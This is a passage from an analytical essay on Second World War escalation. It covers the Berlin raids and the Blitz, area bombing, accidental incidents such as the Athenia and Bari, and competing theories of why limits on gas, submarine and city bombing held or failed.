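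Legro thinks there is evidence that Churchill did know and was looking for an excuse to start bombing cities. He offers several grounds for this:

- Britain may have learned from intercepted messages that Hitler had forbidden attacks on London.
- The raid was far too small to be a deliberate breach of such an important limit.
- Churchill had earlier remarked that any one German raid affected very few people.
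- On 20 July Churchill had asked about bombing Berlin and set 1 September as the date for being ready.

The claim about intercepts comes from a biography of Churchill by David Irving, who based it on an interview with R. V. Jones, the Air Ministry's scientific intelligence chief. Legro concedes that nothing corroborates it, but thinks it possible because British codebreakers were reading some Luftwaffe signals. Irving is an unreliable source, because in 2000 a London court found that he had deliberately misrepresented historical evidence in other books. Even if he reported Jones correctly, Churchill might have known of Hitler's ban without knowing within a day whether Hitler had lifted it.

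The small size of the raid should have made the British suspect an accident, but it did not prove one, because a small raid could also be a test or the first of many. The July minute is better evidence, because it shows that Churchill was interested in bombing Berlin a month before any bombs fell on London. He invited Charles Portal, the head of Bomber Command, to his country house to discuss the idea on 20 July and again on 17 August. But he also wrote that he wanted to be able to respond to attacks on London, which is consistent with both a policy of retaliation and a wish to bomb Berlin whatever Germany did. The German error may have brought the first raid on Berlin forward by only about a week.

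The evidence does not establish that Churchill knew the raid was accidental. It does suggest that he had little interest in finding out, since an accident would not have justified the reply he had already prepared. In his memoirs he wrote that the War Cabinet was in the mood "to hit back, to raise the stakes, and to defy the enemy", which suggests that it was not trying to restore the limit on bombing cities.

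The Past describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement" that protected civilian targets, especially in the two capitals, and Legro also treats the bombing of capitals as a separate limit that was still in force that August. The two sides probably did not have the same limit in mind. Hitler's ban was an internal order, and Churchill had noted that it would be better to wait for longer nights and new Stirling bombers before attacking Berlin. Britain may therefore have spared the city in the early summer mainly because it was hard to reach, and each side could have avoided the other's capital for its own reasons.

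### Hitler's speech and the Blitz

The raids embarrassed the Nazi leaders and enraged Hitler, who went to Berlin on 29 August to take charge of the reprisals. By the next day he had given permission to attack London. At a rally on 4 September he promised "hundredfold vengeance" and said that if the British attacked German cities, Germany would rub out theirs.

On the afternoon of 7 September, about 300 bombers and 600 fighters attacked London, and another 250 bombers followed after dark, guided by the fires. The two attacks killed about a thousand people. The Luftwaffe then bombed the city for 57 consecutive nights, and the wider campaign against British cities, which the press called the Blitz, lasted until May 1941. Sallagar reports that 13,596 people were killed in Greater London between 7 September and the end of 1940.

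Sallagar calls the raids on Berlin a "spurious excuse" for this assault. He thinks Hitler turned to London because he had no better way out of his invasion plan. Hitler had threatened a landing that he and his commanders thought too risky, the Luftwaffe had failed to defeat the RAF in the time he had allowed, and he did not want to back down in public. A draft order of 13 August had already proposed a "ruthless air attack" on London just before the landing, to fill the roads with refugees. On this evidence, London would probably have been heavily bombed in September 1940 even if no British bomber had reached Berlin. But Hitler did not lift his ban until after the Berlin raids, and they may have affected his timing and his willingness to let Göring abandon the attacks on British airfields.

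### Why neither side could see the line

Even in the autumn of 1940, both governments claimed to be attacking military targets. Hitler told Göring to start with London's docks and public utilities and to leave residential districts for a later attack intended to cause mass panic. HistoryNet reports that when a Member of Parliament pressed Churchill in mid-October to bomb German civilians, Churchill replied that Britain wanted to destroy military objectives and that his motto was "Business before pleasure".

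These instructions made little difference to people living near the targets, because London's dockers lived beside the docks and Ruhr workers beside the steelworks. Before the offensive of May 1940, the British chiefs of staff had warned that attacks on the Ruhr would kill many civilians even if crews aimed only at factories. German planners divided London into two target areas. One contained the East End and the docks, and the other covered power stations in the west but also the City and what the planners called the diplomatic quarter.

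Bomber crews also missed their targets. In December 1939 German fighters inflicted heavy losses on British Wellington bombers flying over the North Sea in daylight, and the RAF switched to flying mostly at night. In March 1940 it attacked a German seaplane base on the island of Sylt in the dark, and photographs showed that the raid had failed. Crews flying at night needed large, conspicuous targets, and the air staff preferred targets that gave off their own light, such as certain industrial plants. Sallagar thinks this laid the basis for attacks on whole districts long before British leaders had accepted the idea. He quotes another historian, Basil Collier, who thought a bomber crew over a defended city at night was about as likely to hit a precise target as a blind darts player was to hit a double twenty.

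People on the ground knew only where the bombs had landed. A crew that aimed at a factory and missed could destroy the same street as a crew that aimed at the houses, so each side could mistake the other's errors for deliberate policy. Nearly every night raid could produce such a false alarm, whereas false alarms were only occasional in the earlier model of restraint.

British commanders also began to see an advantage in the disturbance that scattered bombing caused. In July 1940 Portal objected to an order to concentrate on fifteen aircraft and oil plants. He wanted to attack more places, partly because this would alarm people over a wider area and so have more effect on morale. The air staff answered that physical destruction should remain the main object. But if frightening civilians was a benefit, even a secondary one, a commander had less reason to worry about bombs that fell on their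 homes.

### From Coventry to the Baedeker raids

The table gives approximate figures for the best-known raids of the next eighteen months. Histories differ slightly on the number of dead.

| Target | Date | Aircraft sent | People killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coventry | 14–15 November 1940 | 500 | 570 |
| Mannheim | 16–17 December 1940 | 134 | 34 |
| Lübeck | 28–29 March 1942 | 234 | 320 |
| Exeter, Bath, Norwich, York and Canterbury | April–June 1942 | 20 to 150 a night | 1,600 |
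| Cologne | 30–31 May 1942 | 1,047 | 470 |

Coventry made aircraft engines and military vehicles, and many of its workshops stood among the houses of the old centre. Germany could therefore call the city a military target, but it also described its raid there as revenge for a British attack on Munich six days earlier. The War Cabinet approved a raid on Mannheim in answer to Coventry and other attacks on British towns. For the first time, British crews had orders to aim at the centre of a German city. Many missed it, and their bombs fell across a wide area.

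The Mannheim raid was closer to a reprisal than any earlier British raid, since ministers cited a specific German attack and chose a similar target. But it did not lead Germany to stop. By then each side was bombing the other regularly, so neither could point to a restraint it would resume if the enemy did the same.

In August 1941 D. M. Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, reported on more than 600 photographs that British bombers had taken over their targets in June and July. Of the crews who believed they had attacked the right place, one in three had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, where industrial haze hid the ground, the figure was one in ten. A circle with a radius of five miles covers nearly 80 square miles, so even the crews that came within five miles could have bombed a different town.

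After the Butt Report, Britain could either give up the night offensive, at least until its crews could navigate better, or choose targets that they could hit. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry directed Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of enemy civilians, especially industrial workers. Portal, who now headed the RAF, clarified in a note the next day that crews should aim at built-up areas, not at dockyards or aircraft factories. This was area bombing, in which crews attacked a built-up area as a whole instead of a particular military or industrial target in it.

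Inaccuracy only partly explains the change, because an order of July 1941, a month before Butt reported, had already named civilian morale as a main target, alongside German railways. Sallagar regards the decision of 1942 as formal approval for what crews were already doing. Each earlier step had seemed too small to need its own decision. Officials justified the policy by arguing that the morale of German workers was a military objective, and by that definition the promise of 1939 no longer protected factory workers.

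The bombing of Lübeck was an early test of the new policy under Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command in February. The port had modest military importance, but crews could easily find it on the coast, and its old timbered buildings burned well. Hitler responded in April by ordering attacks on the English towns where bombing would most harm civilian life. People soon called these attacks the Baedeker raids, after a German official boasted that the Luftwaffe would bomb every building with three stars in the Baedeker guidebook.

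The Baedeker raids were reprisals in the everyday sense and killed about five times as many people as the attack on Lübeck. They did not deter Britain, and Harris sent more than a thousand bombers to Cologne while the raids were still going on. By 1942 most of the Luftwaffe was fighting in Russia and the Mediterranean, and Germany could no longer threaten to do as much damage to British cities as Britain could do to German ones.

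### Spiral or choice

The idea of reprisal fits Mannheim and the Baedeker raids, but it fits poorly with the British raids of May 1940, which came three months before stray bombs fell on London and drew no German response. Many popular accounts still present these events as a spiral of reprisals that began by accident. World History Encyclopedia, for example, writes that the stray bombs of August 1940 began a "tit-for-tat bombing of civilian areas", and *The Blitz Companion* lists the British raids of 1940–1942 as reprisals in its timeline.

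Sallagar also describes a chain of action and reaction, but he does not think reprisals drove it. In his account, neither government planned a war on cities. Germany began one through Hitler's deliberate but badly judged decision to attack London, while Britain drifted into one through a series of practical solutions to the problems of flying at night. He thinks British leaders' worst mistake was to assume that the enemy shared their idea of a proportionate reply. They expected Hitler to treat a raid on Berlin as a fair response to a raid on London, but he used it to justify a much larger attack.

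The political scientist George Quester suggested in 1966 that Churchill bombed Berlin to provoke the Luftwaffe into attacking London instead of the fighter airfields on which Britain's defence depended. The Luftwaffe did shift its attacks to London, which relieved the airfields. Legro replies that there is little direct evidence for such a plan. The timing also fits the theory poorly, because Fighter Command was in much better condition on 24 August than it would be two weeks later.

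Legro argues that Britain escalated because its air force believed in bombing an enemy's industry and morale, while the Luftwaffe's main role was to support the army. On 7 May 1940 Churchill still opposed unrestricted bombing, because he thought Germany was stronger in the air. By 8 July, after two months of advice from the RAF, he wrote that only "an absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy bombers" on Germany could bring Hitler down. The historian Richard Overy, in *The Bombing War* (2013), likewise treats the British offensive as one that Britain started for its own reasons, not as a reply to German bombing of British cities.

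The events of May and August support this view. In May Germany ignored British raids on its territory, while in August Britain answered a single small raid on London within a day. But the two governments were also in different positions. Germany was winning on the ground and hoped for a settlement, so it had good reason to overlook a few bombs, whereas Britain was alone and expecting an invasion.

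Britain also had few other ways to attack. After France fell, it had no army on the Continent, and a naval blockade would take years to weaken a country that controlled most of Europe's resources. In July 1940 Churchill wrote that he could see no way through other than bombing Germany. Restraint would have let Germany keep its conquests undisturbed, so he may have preferred a war in which both sides bombed cities. If so, German threats could not have deterred him.

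This reply explains a good deal, but not everything. Britain decided on 15 May to bomb the Ruhr, a month before France asked for an armistice. Legro points out that Britain could have used more of its bombers against German submarines and invasion shipping. The lack of other means gave Britain a reason to bomb Germany, but does not in itself explain why it aimed at houses. By the time aiming at houses became official policy, in February 1942, the Soviet Union and the United States had both entered the war, although neither Britain nor America could yet land an army in France.

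## Accidents and false blame

The German crews who bombed London by mistake in August 1940 helped to end the limit on bombing cities. Polish troops gassed German soldiers in the second week of the war, and in 1943 mustard gas from an American ship poisoned hundreds of people in an Italian harbour, but neither accident led to a gas war. Legro argues that governments seized on some accidents and ignored others depending on whether their armed forces already wanted to fight in the way the accident seemed to permit.

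### The Athenia

Under the London Protocol of 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant or passenger ship without providing for the safety of the people on board. Hitler ordered his U-boats to obey this rule. Unrestricted submarine attacks had helped bring the United States into the First World War, and he hoped to avoid fighting either the Americans or the British.

On the evening of 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a U-boat northwest of Ireland torpedoed the British liner Athenia. 112 people died and 1,088 took to the lifeboats. Lemp, the U-boat's captain, said he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. According to Legro, the liner had its lights on and was not zigzagging. The evening was clear, and Lemp had come within about 800 yards, close enough to see that the ship had no guns.

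Legro doubts that Lemp sank a liner on purpose, but he blames the training of U-boat crews more than the confusion of war. Karl Dönitz, their commander, had taught them to attack shipping aggressively and never miss an opportunity. The crews received instructions on following the Protocol only on the eve of war. British submariners had trained mainly to attack warships, and their first mistake of the war was to sink another British submarine. In December 1939 the British submarine Salmon found the German liner Bremen 2,000 yards away, surfaced and ordered it to stop, but a German aircraft drove the submarine off. The Bremen was serving as a troopship, so the Salmon could lawfully have torpedoed it without warning.

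Hitler and the head of his navy were sure that no U-boat had sunk the Athenia. Only Dönitz suspected that one had, and they learned the truth only when Lemp returned at the end of the month. By then Britain had called the attack deliberate and taken defensive measures, some of which went against the spirit of the Protocol. German submariners cited these measures when they asked for permission to attack freely, and by October Germany was largely ignoring the limit.

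Britain was wrong about Hitler's intentions, but it had good reason to distrust a claim of mistaken identity, since a captain who had sunk a liner deliberately could have given the same excuse as Lemp. On 22 September a German naval staff officer suggested letting U-boats sink darkened ships in areas where only British vessels sailed, as long as the captains wrote in their war diaries that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz later testified that the navy never issued such an order, though one of his biographers says the practice was official policy.

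### Mustard gas at the Jasło bridge

On 8 September 1939 German engineers were clearing a bridge that retreating Polish troops had blocked at Jasło, in southern Poland, when explosive charges went off and sprayed the area with a strange-smelling liquid. The engineers slept that night in the same clothes, in a crowded tent. By morning some were ill, and they later developed severe blisters. The German embassy in Washington claimed two dead and twelve injured, according to the Evening Post's *Allegation Against Poles* (1939). *The Poles & Gas Warfare*, in the same New Zealand newspaper, reports that German officers told visiting journalists four men had died.

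General Hermann Ochsner, who commanded Germany's chemical troops, flew to Jasło with two colleagues to investigate. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reprints the account he wrote for the US Army in 1948–1949. Chemical analysis proved that the liquid was mustard gas. But the investigators doubted that the Polish high command had ordered its use, because using gas at a single bridge had no military value and would have branded Poland as the first to break the ban. German headquarters waited anxiously for similar reports from elsewhere, but none came. The Germans later found that the Polish army used the same liquid in gas defence training. Ochsner wrote that the conclusion was "a great relief to us".

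Legro thinks the Germans reached the right answer more through hope than through analysis. Ochsner admits that the evidence about training confirmed what they already believed. But they also had sensible grounds for doubting that Poland had begun gas warfare, because the attack was pointless and there had been no others. Ochsner was writing long afterwards and may have made the inquiry sound more orderly than it was.

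Germany publicized the Jasło incident. Legro reports that General Franz Halder, the army chief of staff, quickly rejected a Foreign Ministry plan to use it for propaganda, apparently for fear of starting a gas war. If so, he did not prevent it for long. Germany had publicly accused the Poles on 17 September and taken neutral reporters to see the injured men. In October it also claimed that Britain had supplied the gas, which the War Office denied, according to the Evening Post's *No Gas Supplied to Poland* (1939). SIPRI describes a worldwide campaign of leaflets and radio broadcasts.

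The German statement of 17 September also promised that Germany would continue to fight humanely. The government was therefore using the gas attack to discredit its enemies while telling them that it did not intend to retaliate with gas. It made a similar accusation that December, when German newspapers said that British cruisers had shelled the warship Admiral Graf Spee with mustard gas and forced it into Montevideo. Uruguayan doctors examined the wounded sailors and found the story false.

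### Freiburg

On 10 May 1940, the day Germany attacked in the west, three German bombers on their way to an airfield near Dijon got lost and bombed the German city of Freiburg by mistake, killing 57 people. TIME's *GERMANY* describes residents looking up, expecting to see another Luftwaffe observation plane. The article places the raid at noon, although the bombers did not take off until almost half past two.

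Germany blamed its enemies for the air raid on Freiburg on 10 May 1940, and German newspapers carried the story the next day. Responsibility was still unsettled in October 1954, so the state government of Baden-Württemberg commissioned an inquiry from the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich. The findings were published in Hoch (1956), *Der Luftangriff auf Freiburg am 10. Mai 1940*.

The false accusation gave Germany a pretext for bombing British cities, but Germany did not use it that spring, even after the British did begin raiding German towns the following night. The accusation could still have weakened British and French restraint. Leaders in both countries knew that their aircraft had not bombed Freiburg, so they had reason to suspect that Germany was inventing an excuse to attack their cities.

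### Bari

On 2 December 1943 more than a hundred German bombers attacked Bari, a port in southern Italy full of Allied supply ships. One of these, the American John Harvey, was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in case Germany started a gas war. The raid released the gas into the harbour, where many sailors were in the water, and clouds of it drifted over the town.

According to The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* (2017), the gas injured 628 military personnel, of whom 83 died. A US military account attributes 69 deaths, mostly of American merchant seamen, wholly or partly to the gas. Legro writes that about 1,000 civilians died at Bari as well as soldiers, many of them from contaminated air and water. That figure must also include people killed by the bombing, and nobody recorded how many civilians the gas killed.

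Secrecy made the disaster worse. Most of the ship's crew did not know what it was carrying, and neither did the authorities ashore, so doctors treated men covered in mustard gas only for exposure and immersion in the sea. Mustard burns take hours to appear, as the engineers at Jasło had found. Doctors who knew about the cargo would have had time to remove the men's clothes and wash them, which might have saved some of those who died.

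Allied commanders then tried to hide the cause of the injuries. They imposed strict censorship at military bases and allowed medical reports to describe the wounds only in general terms. The National Interest says they feared that Germany would take the gas as a sign that an Allied gas attack was imminent. This fear was reasonable, but if German intelligence had discovered the cargo on its own, Allied secrecy would have made it look more like preparation for a surprise attack.

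When the Allies realised they could not keep the accident secret, the Combined Chiefs of Staff prepared a statement. It admitted the accident, called it "a calculated risk", and repeated that the Allies would use gas only if the enemy used it first, but were fully prepared to retaliate. This was probably the best they could do, since it explained why the bombs were there without weakening the threat they were meant to support, although the Germans would still have had to take the explanation on trust.

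Legro contrasts the Allied silence over Bari with Churchill's immediate response to the bombs on London. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Churchill was responding to German bombs, whereas the gas at Bari was American. The Allies could have accused Germany of dropping the gas, but they could not have believed this themselves after checking the ship's cargo.

### Reports that commanders preferred not to hear

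A closer parallel to Jasło occurred on the Eastern Front in the summer of 1941. German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks, one involving a bomber and the others artillery or armoured vehicles. Twelve German soldiers had mustard gas wounds. The military authorities decided that they lacked objective evidence of the attacks, conceded that the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb, and took no further action. They required much stronger proof than Churchill had required before bombing Berlin.

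According to one story, a German shell hit an Allied chemical store at Anzio, south of Rome, and sent gas drifting towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him. If true, this is the clearest case in the war of one enemy accepting another's word about gas. But Legro takes the story from the recollections of a British propaganda official, and both he and SIPRI date it to 1943, although the Allies did not land at Anzio until January 1944.

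The British sometimes decided in advance to ignore a violation. In late 1940 the War Office heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia, and the British commander in the Middle East proposed threatening retaliation. The War Office refused because it doubted that Britain could or would carry out the threat. It feared that publicity without retaliation would show Germany that Britain was afraid of gas warfare. The War Office instructed that if Italy did use gas, "publicity should not (repeat not) be given to the fact".

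In 1942 reports left little doubt that Japan was using gas in China. The British army preferred to ignore them, because retaliation might lead Japan to use gas against India, which had poor defences. By late June 1944 India was no longer in danger, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. Legro sees this as a sign that dislike of gas had shaped their judgement all along. But the Allies had landed in Normandy only three weeks earlier, and their troops there were vulnerable to German gas. The chiefs may simply have had a new reason not to start a gas war with Japan.

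White phosphorus was lawful as smoke, but its legality as a weapon against troops was doubtful. An investigation like the one at Jasło could not have settled the question, because the two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether anyone had broken the rule. It was safer to decide before the landings how to use it, since a German commander under fire would have had little time to consider the legal distinction.

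### Four theories of accidental escalation

Legro tests his explanation against three older ones:

- **Friction** is the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's term for the chance and confusion of war. It makes accidents unavoidable, and escalation most likely where operations are complex, fighting is intense and information is poor.
- **The security dilemma** arises when one side's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe. An accident should lead to escalation when striking first brings a large advantage, or when a side that waits may lose its weapons.
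- **Standard organisation theory** expects all armed forces to want independence, prefer attack and follow their routines. They should escalate with any weapon that they have prepared to use.
- **Military culture** predicts that a service will treat an accident as a provocation if it favours that kind of warfare. If it dislikes it, it will play the accident down.

The table applies these predictions to the main accidents, using Legro's scores. Legro does not discuss Freiburg, so its scores are the ones he gives for German bombing in general.

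| Accident | Friction | Security dilemma | Standard organisation theory | Military culture | Did escalation follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athenia | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jasło | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Freiburg | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| London | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bari | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Military culture is right every time, standard organisation theory twice, and friction and the security dilemma once each. In Legro's own table of seven cases, culture is right in all seven, standard organisation theory in three, and friction and the security dilemma in two each.

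That record is impressive, but seven cases from one war are few, and one of them, a British submarine's sinking of another, broke no limit. Some of the scores are also debatable. Legro says the security dilemma predicts restraint in bombing because no single raid could do devastating damage. But British leaders in 1940 had expected such a raid for years, and their fears matter more to this theory than what German bombers could actually do.

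Britain's reaction to the sinking of the Athenia fits Legro's theory poorly. The Royal Navy thought little of submarine attacks on trade, so on that theory Britain should have been ready to accept that the sinking was a mistake, but it called the attack deliberate. British submarines kept to the rules until the spring of 1940, as Legro would expect, but Britain's other measures helped German submariners argue against restraint.

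Legro also expects a service that dislikes a weapon to avoid making propaganda out of its use. Germany publicised Jasło around the world and falsely blamed its enemies for Freiburg, but did not escalate in either case. His theory predicts what the armed forces did after these incidents better than what their governments said about them.

Legro also has difficulty establishing motives, which he often has to infer from the response he wants to explain. He establishes each service's beliefs mainly from its prewar training, plans and equipment, so the argument is not circular. But evidence that an army disliked gas does not prove that it ignored a particular report for that reason, since an army that liked gas but feared retaliation might have ignored it too.

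### What it took to absorb an accident

Jasło, the Soviet incidents of 1941, Bari and Anzio were at least four events that could have set off a gas war in Europe in 68 months, a rate of about 6 percent a month. Even at a slightly lower rate, restraint would almost certainly have broken down if governments had followed a grim trigger strategy, abandoning it permanently after one apparent violation. They were evidently much more forgiving.

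Governments needed some reason to doubt that the enemy had meant to break the limit. The gas at Jasło had achieved so little, and no other attacks followed, which gave reason for doubt. The small size of the August raid on London gave British ministers a similar reason.

Investigating an attack takes time. Ochsner's committee reached the bridge three or four days after the attack, and Germany could wait because it was winning in Poland and gas at one bridge did not threaten its advance. Churchill, by contrast, called for retaliation against Berlin the day after the bombs fell on London. Even if the British government had waited, it could not have got a truthful answer from Berlin about the Athenia for several weeks, because the German leaders did not know the truth themselves.

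Doubt about an incident and time to investigate it are not enough to preserve a limit that a government would rather give up. Churchill had been preparing to bomb Berlin since July 1940, and German submariners wanted to be free to attack merchant ships. By contrast, the German army did not want a gas war in Poland in 1939, so it looked for evidence that the Polish high command was innocent and was relieved to find it.

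## Fear, usefulness, military habit and taboo as explanations

In September 1939 German officers were relieved to conclude that the Polish high command had not ordered the use of gas at Jasło. They may have feared retaliation, thought gas a poor weapon, planned a different kind of war, or shared the general view that gas was disgraceful. Scholars have used each of these motives to explain wartime restraint. All four explanations predict that Britain and Germany would not gas each other, so the record on gas cannot show which is right. City bombing and submarine attacks on merchant ships, where restraint failed, are a better test.

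### Fear and unreadiness

In *Chemical Warfare: A Study in Restraints* (1968), the American army officer Frederic Brown argued that armies refrained from using gas because they feared retaliation and were unready to start a gas war. No major army had made gas a normal part of its plans, training and supply. A commander who wanted to use it would have had to bring up the shells and prepare his own troops for gas attacks in return. In *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II*, the historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon also cites fear and unreadiness, and adds that allies restrained one another.

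The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald describe in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996) a "virtual consensus" among specialists on three causes of restraint from gas warfare: the warnings each side gave the other, governments' abhorrence of gas, and the armed forces' lack of preparation.

The explanation accounts well for the crises that passed without gas. A government needed a reason to use gas, enough of it, and some protection from retaliation, and it seldom had all three at once. Britain had a reason in the summer of 1940 but was still collecting spray equipment. By July 1944 it had plenty of gas but was winning without using it. Germany in early 1945 had tabun and a desperate leader, but its cities were exposed to Allied bombers. Only the United States, in the summer of 1945, had the gas, a reason to use it and little to fear from retaliation, but Japan surrendered before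 the planned invasion.

Lack of preparation explains less of the restraint later in the war, because governments could pay to prepare. The United States did so from 1942, so lack of gas cannot explain its restraint in 1945. Fear is a more lasting cause, but it did not restrain the use of every weapon equally. In 1939 British ministers feared German bombing at least as much as German gas, yet that fear kept British bombers away from German towns for only eight months.

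### Gas compared with explosives

Gas may not have been worth using. Meselson, the biologist who studied protection against gas, thinks explosives are generally more effective against soldiers with good masks. An explosive shell works in any wind and wrecks guns and buildings as well as killing people. Gas drifts, and mustard gas also contaminates ground that the attacker may want to cross. Every gas bomb takes the place of an explosive one, which is why Admiral King and the British planners of 1944 preferred explosives.

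If both armies have masks, gas may slow both of them and help neither. In the game described earlier, the payoff for using gas alone (T) would then be lower than the payoff for mutual restraint (R), and a government would refrain even if it expected no retaliation. This also explains why Italy and Japan used gas in Ethiopia and China, where most of the soldiers they faced had no proper masks.

But a weapon that is poor on average can still be very good in particular places. General Dill wanted to use gas on crowded landing beaches, and General Marshall wanted to use it against caves. Price and Tannenwald note that armed forces have often rated gas favourably and have never agreed that it is useless. Legro notes that the Allies came to accept burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some still considered gas illegitimate for the same task. A soldier with a flamethrower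 had to get dangerously close to the cave, so usefulness alone does not easily explain the preference for flamethrowers.

This explanation is also hard to reconcile with fear of retaliation. If gas achieved so little, governments had little reason to dread it. Both can hold only if gas was weak against trained soldiers but dangerous to civilians, which is roughly how the British chiefs of staff saw it in 1944.

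The main objection is that the services judging gas already disliked it. An army that neglects a weapon will have few trained crews and badly designed shells, and can then cite the poor results as a reason for neglecting it. The first American trials of tabun, for example, may have understated its value because they used weapons designed for other gases. Services could also overrate a weapon they favoured. The RAF kept believing in bombing through two years of poor results, until the Butt Report showed how few crews were finding their targets.

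### Legro's measure of military culture

Legro tries to explain these judgements. In *Cooperation under Fire*, he observes that most accounts of cooperation concentrate on relations between the two sides, but he looks inside each state first. *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* (1996) argues that each government first forms its preferences, under the influence of its armed services, and only then deals with the enemy. In the game, military culture helps to set the payoffs T, R and P before anyone makes a threat.

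He predicts that a limit will last if the services on both sides dislike the forbidden method. If either side's service has built its plans around that method, the limit will probably fail, regardless of any treaty.

He measured culture by what each service planned, practised and bought before the war, not by the wartime conduct he wanted to explain. He chose wartime decisions on the use of force because they are "least likely cases" in political science terms. A government has strong reason to overrule a service's habits when national survival is at stake, so if habits matter even then, they probably matter elsewhere. Culture fit all seven of his cases of accidents, far more than any rival explanation did, but those cases cover only how governments reacted to mistakes. They don't show whether culture also explains deliberate decisions.

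### How gas became a forbidden weapon

Price and Tannenwald accept that governments feared retaliation with gas, but ask why this fear restrained them more than the fear of firebombing or submarine attacks on civilian shipping, which were also terrible and invited retaliation. They answer that decades of treaties and public argument had set gas apart, so a government that used it first would have crossed a political threshold as well as a military one.

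In their account, gas acquired this status largely by chance. The delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned gas shells before anyone had developed one, and most accepted the ban because they thought it unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies and gas-warfare services in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and funding. This frightened the public into demanding a ban, although defences worked better against gas than against any other new weapon of the time.

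At the Washington conference of 1921–1922, a subcommittee of experts recommended treating gas like explosives and forbidding its use only on cities and other large groups of non-combatants. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, proposed a complete ban instead. Other governments did not resist, partly because they thought he was only repeating earlier treaties, and the Geneva Protocol adopted his wording in 1925. Hughes would have accepted the weaker rule if they had resisted, so the limit might well have been "some gas", the kind of rule that Schelling thought enemies could not keep.

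On this theory, a government could respect the taboo without scruples of its own, because the stigma worked mainly before the war, by discouraging armies from adopting gas as an ordinary weapon. Price and Tannenwald argue that without the stigma, armies would quite possibly have come to use gas routinely. This answers Brown and Moon by making armies' unreadiness for gas warfare a result of the taboo. The Nazi leaders, who murdered Jews with gas, can hardly have found it morally unthinkable, but the theory does not require that they did.

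Unreadiness also had causes other than the stigma. The American army was short of money for almost everything between the wars. Germany started late because the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden it to make gas, a ban that Price and Tannenwald themselves describe as part of a dictated peace.

They also argue that the taboo protected some people more than others. European states had marked themselves as civilised by helping to regulate war, and they felt less bound towards peoples they considered uncivilised. During the Senate debate on the Protocol, David Reed complained that it would stop America from using gas on "the next savage race" it fought. Italy later publicly claimed that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. This attitude could explain the gas attacks on Ethiopia and China, but so could the victims' lack of masks and inability to retaliate. Nazi contempt for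 Slavs did not lead to regular gas warfare on the Eastern Front, which supports fear as the explanation.

The best evidence for the taboo should come from wars in which the victim could not retaliate in kind. Price and Tannenwald list Spain, Korea, Indochina, Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan, along with the American war against Japan. Some of these cases are weaker evidence than they seem. American troops used tear gas in Vietnam, and the American government accused the Soviet Union of using poison in Afghanistan. In the war with Japan, the threat of retaliation was absent for at most the last few months, because until May 1945 the Allies feared that Germany would retaliate in Europe. But the list is long enough to suggest that fear of retaliation in kind was not the only restraint.

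### When a taboo gives way

Dill, Churchill and Marshall were all prepared to use gas first when they thought the stakes were high enough. If leaders set a taboo aside whenever they need the weapon, it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary calculation in which bad publicity is one of the disadvantages. Dolan replies that a real taboo may not restrain a leader who feels an equally strong duty to his own people. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because restraint would confirm the taboo and a willingness to break it would be explained by another duty outweighing it.

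Leaders' reasoning is a better test of these explanations than their final choices. In July 1944 Churchill set conditions for using gas that he never set for explosives, so he held gas to a stricter standard even though he mocked moral objections to it. But he was still willing to consider it, and asked his staff to work out whether the advantages would outweigh the drawbacks. Major General Henderson came closer to expressing a taboo in 1940, when he wrote that if Britain used gas first, some people would wonder whether it mattered who won. Admiral Leahy objected in similarly absolute terms in 1944, though to a proposal for germ warfare against Japan's rice crop. Both men were advisers who did not have to make the final decision.

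### The submarine limit

The limit on submarine warfare had the strongest legal basis of the three, and it failed first. The London Protocol of 1936 applied the old rule for surface warships to submarines, which had to get a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. The protocol allowed few exceptions apart from ships that resisted or refused to stop. Both Britain and Germany had accepted it.

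The rule was clear but hard for a submarine to obey. A submarine relies on concealment, and to give a warning it has to surface, where even a small gun can sink it. It also has no room for a liner's passengers. Britain made the rule more dangerous to obey by arming merchant ships and telling them to report U-boats by radio, which gave Germany an argument for treating merchant ships as part of the British navy.

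The threat of retaliation in kind was also weak. Britain depended on imports by sea, while Germany could trade overland and across the Baltic, so unrestricted submarine warfare would hurt Britain far more. Hitler at first restrained his submarines for political reasons, and when German submariners pressed for more freedom, British submarines could do little damage in return if he granted it.

Other navies later abandoned the rule too. In May 1940 Britain announced that it would sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor. The Nuremberg judges found that Dönitz had broken the Protocol but, citing British and American conduct, declined to base his sentence on that breach. In *Which norms matter?*, Legro (1997) concludes that the cultures of the armed services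 did more than the strength of the international rules to determine which limits held.

### Six predictions

The table gives each explanation's prediction of whether Britain or Germany would be the first to break each limit against the other. The culture column follows Legro's argument. The other predictions are inferences, because the other writers were mainly trying to explain why gas was not used.

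| Method and country | Fear and unreadiness | Usefulness | Military culture | Taboo | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, Germany | Break | Break | Break | Keep | Broke it in autumn 1939 |
| Submarines, Britain | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Kept it until spring 1940 |
| City bombing, Germany | Break | Keep | Keep | Unclear | Kept it until September 1940 |
| City bombing, Britain | Keep | Keep | Break | Unclear | Began raids in May 1940 |
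| Gas, Germany | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Kept it |
| Gas, Britain | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Kept it |

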